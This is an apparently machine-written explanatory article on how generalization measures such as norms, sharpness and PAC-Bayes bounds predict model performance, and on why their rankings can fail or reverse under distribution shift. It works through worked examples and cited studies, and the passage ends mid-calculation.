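# Why measures that predict generalization on familiar data can fail or reverse on shifted data, and what this means for choosing models

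## What is a generalization measure, and what does it mean for one to fail?

A generalization measure is a number that researchers calculate from a trained machine-learning model and the available data to predict how well the model will do on new data. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Those examples already have labels, so the aim is for the model to be right about new ones, an ability called generalization.

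Such a number is mostly useful for choosing between models. A team building an image classifier usually trains several, varying the step size, the number of layers and the random starting point, and then deploys one. If the team had labelled data from the place of deployment, it could test every model on that data and keep the best, but often it has none. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic system trained on data from patients in Beijing and Shanghai that hospitals in Guangzhou might want to use. The scans from Guangzhou have no labels, so nobody can count the system's mistakes there.

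Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured this difficulty in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying such cases. One dataset contains small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals, and the model has to tell whether a patch contains tumour. The researchers trained on three hospitals, used a fourth for validation and tested on the fifth. Accuracy averaged 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the fifth hospital. Across ten training runs that differed only in the random seed, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Some models did well on both the training hospitals and the fifth, but Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them from the training and validation data alone.

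A measure that worked across hospitals would fill this gap. We can't easily discuss whether any measure does until we settle what changes between hospitals, what counts as good performance, and how to score a forecast.

### What changes when the data shift

Each input $X$, such as an image patch, has a label $Y$. Training examples come from some probability distribution $P(X,Y)$. New examples are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution and shifted if they come from a different one. Most papers call shifted data out-of-distribution, or OOD. Since $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, a shift can change the distribution of inputs $P(X)$, the rule $P(Y\mid X)$ that links inputs to labels, or both.

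In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. The tissue patches come close to this because the hospitals stain their slides differently, which changes the colours but not whether a patch contains a tumour.

Concept shift changes $P(Y\mid X)$. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a moved threshold. For instance, if a clinic raises the blood-pressure reading at which it records hypertension, some patients who used to count as positive now count as negative, although the patients have not changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an example from toxic language detection, where the same slur can be abuse from one speaker and a reclaimed word from another, and it may be impossible to tell which from the text alone.

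In subpopulation shift, the data mix several groups whose proportions change, from $\sum_k \alpha_k P_k$ to $\sum_k \beta_k P_k$, while each group's own distribution $P_k$ stays the same. Koh and colleagues include a dataset of online comments grouped by the demographic identities they mention. A standard model labelled 92.2% of all comments correctly but only 56.0% in its worst group, so it would be much less accurate on a site whose comments came mainly from that group.

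The kinds of shift overlap in practice. A change in the mix of groups will also change $P(Y\mid X)$ overall if the input does not reveal the group. To measure the kinds separately, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) first pairs inputs from the old and new distributions using optimal transport, which keeps the paired inputs as close as possible overall, and then compares the labels within each pair. Yu and colleagues report that covariate shift dominates in images and text, whereas concept shift is common in tabular data, probably because the tables leave out important variables.

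Under covariate shift, the old labels are still informative about the new inputs, at least where the new inputs resemble the old ones, but under an arbitrary concept shift they no longer are. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* points out that this change lies outside the learning procedure, and that no model can be robust to every possible change in the rule relating inputs to labels. The same must be true of any measure computed only from the old data.

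### The families of measures

Many measures began as parts of generalization bounds, which are mathematical guarantees that a model's error on new data stays below some quantity. For modern neural networks, most of these guarantees are vacuous, such as a guarantee that the error rate is below 100%. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, therefore treat both bounds and measures as diagnostics for comparing models. A measure used this way needs to rank models correctly.

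The crudest generalization measure is parameter count, the number of weights in a model. A related measure from learning theory is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. Both depend only on the architecture, so two trained copies of the same network get the same value even if they learned different things.

Norms are calculated from the weights after training. They include the square root of the sum of the squared weights, the weights' distance from their starting values, and the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products. Margins are calculated from the model's outputs. The margin on an example is the score the model gives the correct label minus the highest score it gives any other label. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang,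 Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) uses the 10th percentile of the margins over the training set, because a single unusual example could determine the minimum. In theory, models with smaller norms and larger margins generalize better.

Sharpness is the rise in training loss when someone disturbs the weights slightly. (The loss is the penalty for wrong or hesitant answers that training tries to reduce.) In its worst-case form, with $L$ for the training loss, $w$ for the weights and $\rho$ for the size of the largest disturbance allowed,

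$$S_\rho(w)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(w+\delta)-L(w).$$

If a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$, the minimum is at zero and a disturbance of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01. If the loss is $100w^2$, the minimum is in the same place but the same disturbance raises the loss by 1, so this minimum is a hundred times sharper. Jiang and colleagues instead look for the largest disturbance that keeps the training error at or below 10%, and divide the norm of the weights by it. PAC-Bayes measures, named after a branch of learning theory, average over random disturbances instead of using the worst one. Adaptive sharpness scales the disturbance of each weight to the weight's size.

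Some measures are statistics of the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The gradient's variance shows how noisy training was. The input-gradient norm uses the gradient with respect to the input instead, and measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input, such as the pixels of an image.

Information criteria, which come from statistics, add a penalty for complexity to a measure of misfit. The oldest, Akaike's, is $2k-2\ln \mathcal{L}$, where $k$ is the number of parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. Later versions replace $k$ with an estimate of how much of the model's flexibility the fit uses.

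Calibration measures compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. The usual one, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the differences. If average confidence in a bin is 90% and 80% of the answers are correct, the difference is 0.1.

Most practitioners measure generalization by held-out accuracy. They set some labelled examples aside before training and count how many the model gets right afterwards. Jiang and colleagues don't class this as a complexity measure, because their complexity measures may not use a validation set. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives the theorist's reason, which is that a test score estimates the error precisely but doesn't explain why the error is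 low. That matters little to someone who only wants a good model, so *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on corrupted images, compares validation accuracy with the other measures as one more way of choosing.

High accuracy and wide margins suggest that a model will generalize well, while high sharpness suggests that it will generalize poorly. Researchers usually flip the signs of measures where necessary so that a larger value always predicts a worse result.

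### Three targets

"Worse result" can mean different things, and papers often switch between them without comment. Let $A_{\text{train}}$, $A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{shift}}$ be a model's accuracy on its training data, on in-distribution test data and on shifted data. The generalization gap is $A_{\text{train}}-A_{\text{in}}$, and the shifted gap is $A_{\text{train}}-A_{\text{shift}}$. A hospital cares about $A_{\text{shift}}$ itself rather than either gap.

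The two gaps have a part in common:

$$A_{\text{train}}-A_{\text{shift}}=(A_{\text{train}}-A_{\text{in}})+(A_{\text{in}}-A_{\text{shift}}).$$

So a measure can correlate with the shifted gap just because it predicts the generalization gap contained in it, even if the measure is unrelated to the effect of the shift. To guard against this, Nakai and colleagues also score measures against the last bracket alone, which is the loss of accuracy from clean to shifted test data.

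A model can also have a small gap and low accuracy. A model with 100% accuracy on its training data and 80% on shifted data has a shifted gap of 20 points. Another with 70% and 60% has a gap of only 10 points but makes twice as many mistakes on the shifted data. Nakai and colleagues give this warning about their own results, because their test of model choice rewards small shifted gaps. The problem doesn't arise when every model fits its training data perfectly, because each gap then equals the error rate on the test data. Dziugaite and colleagues train all their networks to zero training error, so ranking them by generalization gap also ranks them by test error. When training accuracy varies, whether a measure looks good can depend on whether it is used to predict the gap or the test error.

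The shifted gap can also overstate the damage done by the shift, because the new data may simply be harder. Koh and colleagues discuss the detection of wheat heads in photographs of fields in Europe and North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense heads are hard for any model to tell apart, even one trained on those fields. To check for this, they hold the test data fixed and add some data from the new source to the training set. With the tissue patches, they moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the original drop was due to unfamiliar data. In the same kind of check on records of police stops in New York, models trained specifically on the worst-served groups and places did no better on them, so the disparities there did not come from a shift.

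This matters less for ranking models, because a harder test set that lowers every model's score by the same number of points changes every gap but not the order of the gaps.

### Scoring a measure

The usual score is the Kendall rank correlation. For every pair of models one checks whether the measure and the target put the two in the same order. With $\mu_i$ for the measure's value on model $i$, $g_i$ for its gap and $n$ for the number of models,

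$$\tau=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i-g_j).$$

This is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. It runs from $-1$ to $+1$, and a measure unrelated to the gap scores about zero.

Jiang and colleagues noticed that a measure can earn a respectable $\tau$ cheaply. Suppose that it registers only the depth of a network, the number of layers, and is random otherwise. If depth happens to have a large effect on generalization, the measure will order many pairs correctly, yet it gives no help with two networks of equal depth. Their answer is the granulated score. They trained networks under every combination of seven settings (batch size, learning rate, depth and so on) with three values for each, or $3^7=2187$ combinations. They then formed small groups in which one setting varies and the other six stay fixed, calculated $\tau$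 within each group, and averaged:

$$\psi_i=\text{average of }\tau\text{ over groups where only setting } i \text{ varies},\qquad \Psi=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i.$$

The depth-only measure gets $\tau=0.362$ in their data but $\Psi=0.11$. Each group has only three models, which form three pairs, so a single group provides almost no information. The information comes from averaging over as many as 729 groups for each setting.

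Averages have a drawback of their own, and Dziugaite and colleagues built their criticism of the granulated score on it. They compare two training configurations that differ in one setting, train each with ten random seeds, and compute the sign error, here in terms of the differences $\Delta\mu$ and $\Delta g$ between a run from one configuration and a run from the other:

$$\text{SE}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\operatorname{sign}(\Delta\mu)\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta g)\big].$$

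Without ties, the mean sign error is the share of pairs in the wrong order, and random guessing would average 0.5. Over a given set of pairs it equals $(1-\tau)/2$, so by itself it adds nothing to Kendall's correlation. Their new step is to report the maximum over all pairs of configurations instead of the mean, which they call the robust sign error. A measure that is always right in nine comparisons of configurations and always wrong in the tenth has a mean sign error of 0.1 and a robust sign error of 1. This severe standard suits a theory of generalization, which ought to hold everywhere in its domain, better than it suits an engineer who can tolerate an occasional bad comparison. But the engineer still needs to know where the bad comparisons are, and the mean doesn't show that.

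Dziugaite and colleagues also discard pairs whose gaps differ by less than sampling noise, because these pairs have no true order to predict. Of 4,000 comparisons in which only the network's width changed, 328 remained.

None of these statistics tests the choice itself. For that, Nakai and colleagues use normalized regret. Let $y$ be the shifted gap, $\hat r$ the model that the measure ranks first, $r^*$ the best model in the candidate pool and $r^-$ the worst. Then

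$$\bar R=\frac{y(\hat r)-y(r^*)}{y(r^-)-y(r^*)}.$$

A value of 0 means the choice was the best available, and 1 means it was the worst. The same formula works with error on shifted data instead of the gap.

### Four models

For example, four models, A to D, might have values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a measure where a low value predicts a small generalization gap. If their gaps are 2, 3, 5 and 6 percentage points, the measure and the gap rank all six pairs of models the same way, so $\tau=+1$. Choosing the model with the lowest value then gives A, the best model.

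On shifted data the gaps are 14, 12, 13 and 9. Only the pair B and C keeps the predicted order. One agreement and five disagreements give $\tau=(1-5)/6=-0.67$ and a sign error of 0.83. The measure selects model A, which now has the largest gap, so the normalized regret is 1. The table compares this result with two other possible arrangements of the same four shifted gaps.

| Gaps of A, B, C, D | Kendall correlation | Sign error | Normalized regret |
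|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 6 (in-distribution) | +1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 14, 12, 13, 9 (shifted) | −0.67 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 12, 14, 9, 13 (shifted, alternative) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 12, 9, 13, 14 (shifted, alternative) | +0.67 | 0.17 | 0.6 |

With gaps of 12, 14, 9 and 13, the measure no longer predicts the gap. Choosing by it gives a gap of 12, which is also the average result of choosing at random, so the team has wasted some effort but is no worse off. With gaps of 14, 12, 13 and 9, the measure has reversed, and choosing by it is worse than choosing at random. A reversed measure is still informative, because anyone who knew about the reversal in advance could choose the model with the highest value and get D, the best one. But discovering the reversal requires labelled shifted data, and a team with enough of that can test its candidates directly.

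The last row shows that a measure can correlate well with generalization and still be a poor basis for choosing a model. It ranks five of the six pairs correctly, but choosing by it is no better than choosing at random because the one error is in the order of the top two models.

Whether a measure fails also depends on what it is meant to predict. In the reversed case, subtracting each model's generalization gap from its shifted gap gives the accuracy lost between in-distribution and shifted test data, which is 12, 9, 8 and 3 points. The measure's correlation with this loss is $-1$. The reversal was less complete for the shifted gap because that gap also includes the generalization gap. If A, B and C fit their training data perfectly but D reached only 90%, their accuracies on shifted data would be 86, 88, 87 and 81%. D would have the smallest shifted gap but make the most mistakes, and the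 same measure would have a correlation of $+0.33$ with the error rate, despite its negative correlation with the shifted gap.

Four models are too few to establish a reversal, though they can illustrate one. Four different gaps can be ordered in 24 ways, and 4 of those give a correlation of $-0.67$ or lower, so a measure unrelated to the shifted gap would have a correlation this low one time in six.

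## How reliable are the measures before the data shift?

A reversal on shifted data means little if the measure never worked on in-distribution data. Jiang and colleagues ran the first large test of whether measures predict in-distribution generalization. They calculated more than 40 measures on over 10,000 small image classifiers. Each classifier was trained on either CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, or SVHN, a set of digits cropped from street photographs of house numbers, and was tested on images from the same source.

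Sharpness measures, including the PAC-Bayes ones, predicted generalization best. Many norms did badly, and several correlated negatively with the generalization gap, so networks with larger norms tended to have smaller gaps. The product of the layers' spectral norms, which appears in a well-known generalization bound, did particularly badly. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. The negative correlations appeared mainly when Jiang and colleagues varied settings that add randomness to training. So even without a data shift, a measure with theoretical support can rank models in reverse order.

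Even some of the better scores were modest. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two granulated scores from the study, 0.360 for a measure that combines average-case sharpness with the weight norm and 0.398 for its worst-case counterpart. A score of 0.398 means about 70% of pairs were in the right order. Removing the weight norm from these formulas hardly changed the correlation.

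### What the averages hid

Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks under 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and dataset, and calculated the robust sign error of 24 measures. All 24 scored 1, which means that for each measure there was at least one comparison of two combinations in which it put every usable pair of networks in the wrong order.

The measures failed more often in some settings than in others. Most worked well when the training-set size changed, where the gap generally shrinks as the data grow. The form of a typical bound, $\sqrt{c/n}$, does not guarantee this success. Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $c$ measures complexity, but $c$ depends on the trained weights and can grow with $n$. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights) sometimes rose with more data, mostly in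 shallow, narrow networks.

The effect of depth on generalization was much harder to predict. Every measure failed completely in some comparison of depths, and many failed in most of them. One of the better measures, a PAC-Bayes flatness measure that scales the random disturbance to the size of each weight, did well when depth went from three blocks of layers to four but failed completely when it went from four to five. Nearly all of its failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfit badly. Every measure also failed in some comparison of widths, though width affected generalization so little that few comparisons remained. Norms did better than the other measures when only the learning rate changed.

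On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, even on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found measures that did. Dziugaite and colleagues point to differences in the networks. Most of the earlier ones used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and theirs did not. The two studies also used different ranges of settings, and only the later one filtered out noisy pairs. Both tested small convolutional networks on the same two datasets, so such choices seem to be enough to make a useful measure useless.

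The worst case over so many comparisons is a hard test, and the measures were still somewhat informative. On SVHN alone, some were reliable in 90% of the comparisons. In a separate test, Dziugaite and colleagues fitted one straight line per measure to predict the generalization gap across all settings. Many measures beat a constant guess, with the path norm and some PAC-Bayes measures among the best.

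They also give a simple example of how a measure can predict error without causing it. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, given by a weight vector $w$. Its training rule picks the shortest $w$ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The error is then provably at most about $\rho\|w\|/n$, where $\rho$ is the radius of the data. But doubling $w$ after training doubles the value of this formula without changing the boundary or any prediction. The norm $\|w\|$ is informative only because the training rule made it depend on the data, and a different way of training can weaken that dependence.

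### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis looked for such loosening in deep networks. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They changed only the learning rate or the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) between series of runs.

Three combinations of optimizer and learning rate gave nearly the same test error but very different path norms. With SGD with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near $10^{-1}$ and did not consistently rise or fall. With Adam at 0.001, it started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew.

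The direction of the trend can also change. Replacing some training labels with wrong ones makes a task harder, so a good measure should rise with the share of wrong labels. The path norm rose under SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, but with a learning rate of 0.001 it fell, with values between $10^4$ and $10^5$. Taken separately, the two experiments support opposite conclusions about whether the path norm is a good measure.

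Part of the explanation may be that training keeps changing the weights after the network's answers have stopped changing. The usual loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in answers that are already right, so its outputs and weights can keep growing. In one run with Adam, the path norm kept rising after the network had fitted every training example, while with SGD it slowly declined. Zhang and Louis also compare this to linear regression, where the same norm can grow with the amount of data or level off, depending on which of many perfect fits the training method favours.

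The PAC-Bayes origin measure is steadier, and many researchers regard it as one of the most reliable. Apart from details of scaling, it is

$$C=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{n}{\delta}+10\right)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest amount of random noise on the weights that keeps the average training error within 10%, and $\delta$ is the probability with which the underlying bound may fail. The name comes from $\|w\|$, the distance of the weights from the origin. A network with small weights that tolerates a lot of noise gets a low value.

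Zhang and Louis calculated the measure for ResNet-50 on three datasets of increasing difficulty: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The test errors differed clearly and fell at different rates as the training set grew, but the measure gave almost the same curve for all three. In the experiment with wrong labels, changing the optimizer moved the measure far more than corrupting the labels did. It rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 under Adam as the number of wrong labels increased, but stayed between 12 and 13 under SGD at the same learning rate.

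To compare measures, they took pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and calculated the median of $|\ln C_r-\ln C_s|$, where $C_r$ and $C_s$ are the measure's values on the two networks. They did this for three architectures on two datasets, varying the learning rate, optimizer, stopping rule and seed. The table gives the medians over the six groups and the factor by which each measure typically differed between two networks with similar test errors.

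| Measure | Median log difference | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes origin, noise scaled to each weight | 0.084 | 1.1 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes origin | 0.516 | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance from starting weights | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | about $10^{28}$ |

A stable measure isn't necessarily useful. Parameter count, in the first row, is the same for every trained copy of an architecture, so it cannot rank them. The last row looks worse than it is, because squaring a measure doubles its log difference without changing how it ranks models, and a product with one factor per layer behaves like a high power. On CIFAR-10 the spectral product's median was 3.6 for a small network and 162 for the 121-layer DenseNet. A large value in this table therefore shows that a measure's size is hard to interpret, but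 it is a weaker guide to how often the measure orders two models wrongly.

### The invariance argument

One could object that small differences in test error hide real differences between the networks. Zhang and Louis answer this with a case in which the networks compute exactly the same function. Many modern networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. In an idealized version, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant $c$ has no effect on the output, so $L(c\theta)=L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Differentiating both sides gives

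$$\nabla L(c\theta)=\tfrac{1}{c}\nabla L(\theta).$$

Now take a training step from $c\theta$ with a learning rate of $c^2\eta$ instead of $\eta$:

$$c\theta-c^2\eta\,\nabla L(c\theta)=c\,\big(\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)\big).$$

The result is again $c$ times what the original network would have reached, so the two networks still give identical answers. Repeating this with a slightly larger factor at every step leads to their theorem that an ordinary run with a fixed learning rate is equivalent to one whose learning rate grows exponentially and whose weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) changes to match. After $t$ steps, the second run's weights are $\alpha^{-t}$ times as large as the first's, for a constant $\alpha$ slightly below 1. With $\alpha=0.9999$, they are about 22,000 times as large after 100,000 steps.

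A measure that depends on the size of the weights can't be right about both networks, because its value is much worse for one of them even though they make the same mistakes. In an experiment on MNIST, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude as the growth factor increased, while the test error barely changed.

Few people train with exponentially growing learning rates, so the theorem shows a flaw in principle more than a practical risk. It may also be reasonable for a measure to respond to the optimizer, because optimizers affect which function a network learns. Zhang and Louis accept this and object only to large changes in a measure when the network's predictions stay essentially fixed. They prefer to estimate how likely random weights are to produce a function that fits the training data. This estimate correctly ranks MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 by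 difficulty. But it depends only on the architecture and the data, so it gives every trained copy of a network the same value and can't help anyone choose between them.

### Two stronger results

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose a measure that ignores overall scale and still differs between trained copies. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures of the loss in different directions. Older sharpness measures take the sum of these curvatures or the largest one. Rényi sharpness depends on how unevenly the total is divided. With $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$, it is

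$$-H_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_i p_i^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ now denotes a positive number other than 1 that sets how much the largest curvatures count. With $\alpha=2$, curvatures of 5 and 5 give $\ln 0.5=-0.69$, and curvatures of 9 and 1 give $\ln 0.82=-0.20$. The sum is 10 in both cases, but the second minimum counts as sharper. Multiplying every curvature by 100 changes neither value, so the growing weights in the invariance argument would not affect this measure.

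Zhang and colleagues tested two sizes of ResNet and a small vision transformer (a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches) on CIFAR-10, and also tested ResNets on two harder datasets. They varied the learning rate, optimizer, batch size and weight decay. They found that Rényi sharpness had a stronger Kendall correlation with the generalization gap than the older sharpness measures, the weight norm and the PAC-Bayes measures did.

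However, they plotted it at whichever $\alpha$ gave the highest correlation, which someone choosing a model would not know beforehand. Their rule for setting $\alpha$ from the shape of the Hessian's spectrum agreed with the best value in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. The older sharpness measures also benefited from a tuned disturbance size. More importantly, they compared only networks of the same architecture, so they did not test the changes in depth and width that caused so much trouble for Dziugaite and colleagues.

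Cheng and colleagues suspected that earlier studies lost information by combining sharpness and complexity into one formula. They kept the two numbers separate and, only when one model was lower on both, predicted that it would have the smaller gap. The contradiction rate is the share of these predictions that were wrong. They tried sixteen pairs of measures on twelve collections of 24 to 58 networks each. The networks in a collection shared an architecture, dataset and optimizer but differed in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum.

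The most consistent pair of measures combined wide-range sharpness with a function norm. Wide-range sharpness is the average rise in training loss when random noise is added to every weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. The function norm is the overall size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting each example's average score. The table shows the results for eight collections. The first two columns of figures give the share of all pairs of networks that each measure orders wrongly by itself.

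| Networks | Sharpness alone wrong | Function norm alone wrong | Contradiction rate of the pair | No prediction | $R^2$ of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 13.3% | 25.7% | 1.5% | 37% | 0.95 |
| VGG13 | 21.2% | 24.1% | 2.8% | 42% | 0.97 |
| ResNet18, no normalization | 19.1% | 16.2% | 1.5% | 33% | 0.85 |
| VGG13, no normalization | 17.5% | 13.1% | 3.4% | 26% | 0.85 |
| WideResNet | 5.8% | 10.9% | 1.7% | 14% | 0.95 |
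| Vision transformer | 26.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% | 24% | 0.82 |
| WideResNet, no normalization | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% | 34% | 0.32 |
| Vision transformer, no normalization | 32.0% | 17.2% | 12.8% | 32% | 0.74 |

The "no prediction" column can be calculated from the three before it. If the measures are wrong on shares $a$ and $b$ of all pairs and the contradiction rate is $p$, then without ties they disagree on a share $(a+b-2p)/(1-2p)$. For ResNet18 that share is 37%, so the 1.5% contradiction rate applies only to the remaining 63% of pairs. Dropping the pairs where they disagree would make any two measures look better. But if the two measures' mistakes on ResNet18 were independent, the contradiction rate would be about 5%, so the observed 1.5% suggests that they complement each other. For the vision transformer, independence would also give about 5%, but the observed rate was 9.4%.

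The last column gives the share of the variation in the gap, across all networks in the collection, explained by a linear combination of the two measures. For ResNet18, this share was 0.86 for sharpness alone, 0.20 for the function norm alone and 0.95 for both. Cheng and colleagues fitted the combination separately for each collection and evaluated it on the same networks, which makes the fit look somewhat better than it would on new ones.

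The size of the disturbance mattered more than the exact formula for sharpness. For ResNet18 without normalization, pairing the weight norm with sharpness at an infinitesimal scale gave a contradiction rate of 49.5%, no better than guessing. Pairing it with wide-range sharpness gave 3.4%. The function norm was most useful when the researchers pooled architectures. In a pool of 152 networks of four kinds, it gave a contradiction rate of 2.1% with wide-range sharpness, compared with 29.9% for the weight norm. For the WideResNet without normalization, all sixteen pairs of measures had contradiction rates of at least 27.7%.

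Both studies define the generalization gap as test loss minus training loss, while other work on this subject usually defines it as a difference in accuracy. Doubling all of a network's output scores leaves its answers and accuracy unchanged but doubles the function norm and increases the loss on confident mistakes. The function norm may therefore succeed partly because it predicts overconfidence, which matters less to someone who wants the model with the fewest errors.

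### What "predicts well in-distribution" can mean

Before a shift, several measures order most pairs of networks correctly within one architecture. Wide-range sharpness alone was right on 94% of pairs in one collection, but on only 54% when the networks had no normalization layers. A measure's reliability therefore also depends on which networks are being compared.

A claim that a measure predicts generalization also needs to specify what the measure predicts and how finely it can distinguish models. A high correlation with the gap in loss may not hold for accuracy. A high average score doesn't show that a measure can separate the leading candidates, especially when the score leaves out pairs whose gaps are nearly equal, as it does in Dziugaite and colleagues' work. A correlation may also exist only because one training setting, such as the learning rate, affects both the measure and the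 error.

The measure's correlation in the same pool before the shift is therefore the relevant baseline for tests on shifted data. A fall from $+0.6$ to $-0.6$ would be a real reversal, but a fall from $+0.1$ to $-0.1$ could easily be noise in a measure that was barely informative before the shift.

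## How can a ranking of models reverse when the data change?

A measure that ranks every model correctly on in-distribution data can rank them all backwards on shifted data, even without noise or bad luck. This can happen simply because the models rely to different degrees on a pattern that no longer holds after the shift.

Suppose that a classifier has to tell two kinds of animal apart in photographs and can use two features. The animal's shape is a core feature, which means that its link to the label is the same in old and new data. It gives the right answer 80% of the time. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but less well, or even oppositely, in the shifted data. It is right 90% of the time in the training data and a fraction $s$ of the time in the shifted data. Each model in the candidate pool goes by the background for a random share $q$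 of the photographs and by the shape for the rest, so its accuracies are

$$A_{\text{in}}=0.8+0.1q,\qquad A_{\text{shift}}=0.8+(s-0.8)q.$$

| Share $q$ judged by background | In-distribution | Shifted, $s=0.85$ | Shifted, $s=0.8$ | Shifted, $s=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 82.5% | 81.25% | 80% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 82.5% | 80% | 55% |
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 80% | 30% |
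| Kendall correlation with in-distribution accuracy | | +1 | 0 | −1 |

At $s=0.85$ the ranking is unchanged, although every model that uses the background has lost accuracy and the differences between models have halved. At $s=0.8$ all the models are equally accurate, so in-distribution accuracy no longer helps to choose between them. At $s=0.3$ the ranking has completely reversed, and choosing by in-distribution accuracy gives a model that is right 30% of the time when one that is right 80% of the time was available. The ranking reverses once $s$ falls below 0.8, even while the background is still a better guide than guessing (0.5). When the background is right 70% of the time, for example, a model that follows it would be right more often if it followed the shape.

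Any measure that tracks in-distribution success reverses in the same way. If sharpness had a Kendall correlation of $+0.6$ with in-distribution error in this pool, its correlation with shifted error at $s=0.3$ would be $-0.6$, because the shift reverses the order of every pair of models. A measure that ranked the models more accurately before the shift therefore ranks them less accurately afterwards. No formula that uses only the model and the training data can solve this problem, because it gives the same value whether $s$ is 0.85 or 0.3, and the correct rankings in those two cases are opposite.

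The choice of target matters here too, because at $s=0.85$ the model that uses only the background loses the most accuracy to the shift but is still the most accurate on shifted data.

Whether a ranking reverses also depends on which models are compared. If all the models rely on the background for 20% of the photographs but differ in how well they recognize shapes, even a severe shift may not change their order. At $s=0.3$, a model that recognizes shapes with 70% accuracy scores 74% in-distribution and 62% on shifted data, while one that recognizes them with 85% accuracy scores 86% and 74%. A reversal requires the models to differ more in what they rely on than in how skilled they are.

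Moving the animals to new backgrounds is a covariate shift if a photograph always contains enough information to identify the animal. For a model that recognizes shapes imperfectly, the move acts as a concept shift, because the best way to weigh shape against background has changed.

### A spurious feature in linear regression

In the example the models' reliance on the background was simply given. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, proved that a similar reversal can occur when linear regression chooses the weights. They assume that the data follow

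$$y=\gamma^\top x_{\text{inv}}+\varepsilon,\qquad x_{\text{spu},j}=y+\alpha_j\eta_j.$$

The invariant features $x_{\text{inv}}$ correspond to core features, and the target $y$ depends on them through weights $\gamma$ that are the same everywhere. Each spurious feature is a noisy copy of the target, and $\alpha_j$ sets how noisy. The noise terms $\varepsilon$ and $\eta_j$ are independent, symmetric around zero, and rarely extreme. Only the $\alpha_j$ differ between the training data and the shifted data.

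Under the theorem, adding another spurious feature to a regression on some of these features lowers the expected squared error on in-distribution data. It also raises the error on shifted data if the new feature's noise level has changed enough. A technical assumption excludes features that the regression would ignore.

Adding the new feature lowers the in-distribution error whenever the feature's best weight is not zero, because the regression could have matched its earlier error by giving the feature a weight of zero. To prove that the error can rise on shifted data, Teney and colleagues split it into two parts. The first is the error that would remain if the regression had been fitted to the shifted data, and adding a feature reduces it for the same reason. The second is the extra error from using weights fitted to the training data. It contains a term that grows with the square of the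 change in the feature's noise variance, so a large enough change makes the extra error outweigh the improvement.

With one feature of each kind, the calculation fits in a few lines. Let $\gamma=1$, let $\varepsilon$ have variance 1, and let the spurious feature's noise have variance 1 in training and $v$ after the shift. Regression on the invariant feature alone has an expected squared error of 1 on both datasets. Regression on both features gives each a weight of one half, and its error is

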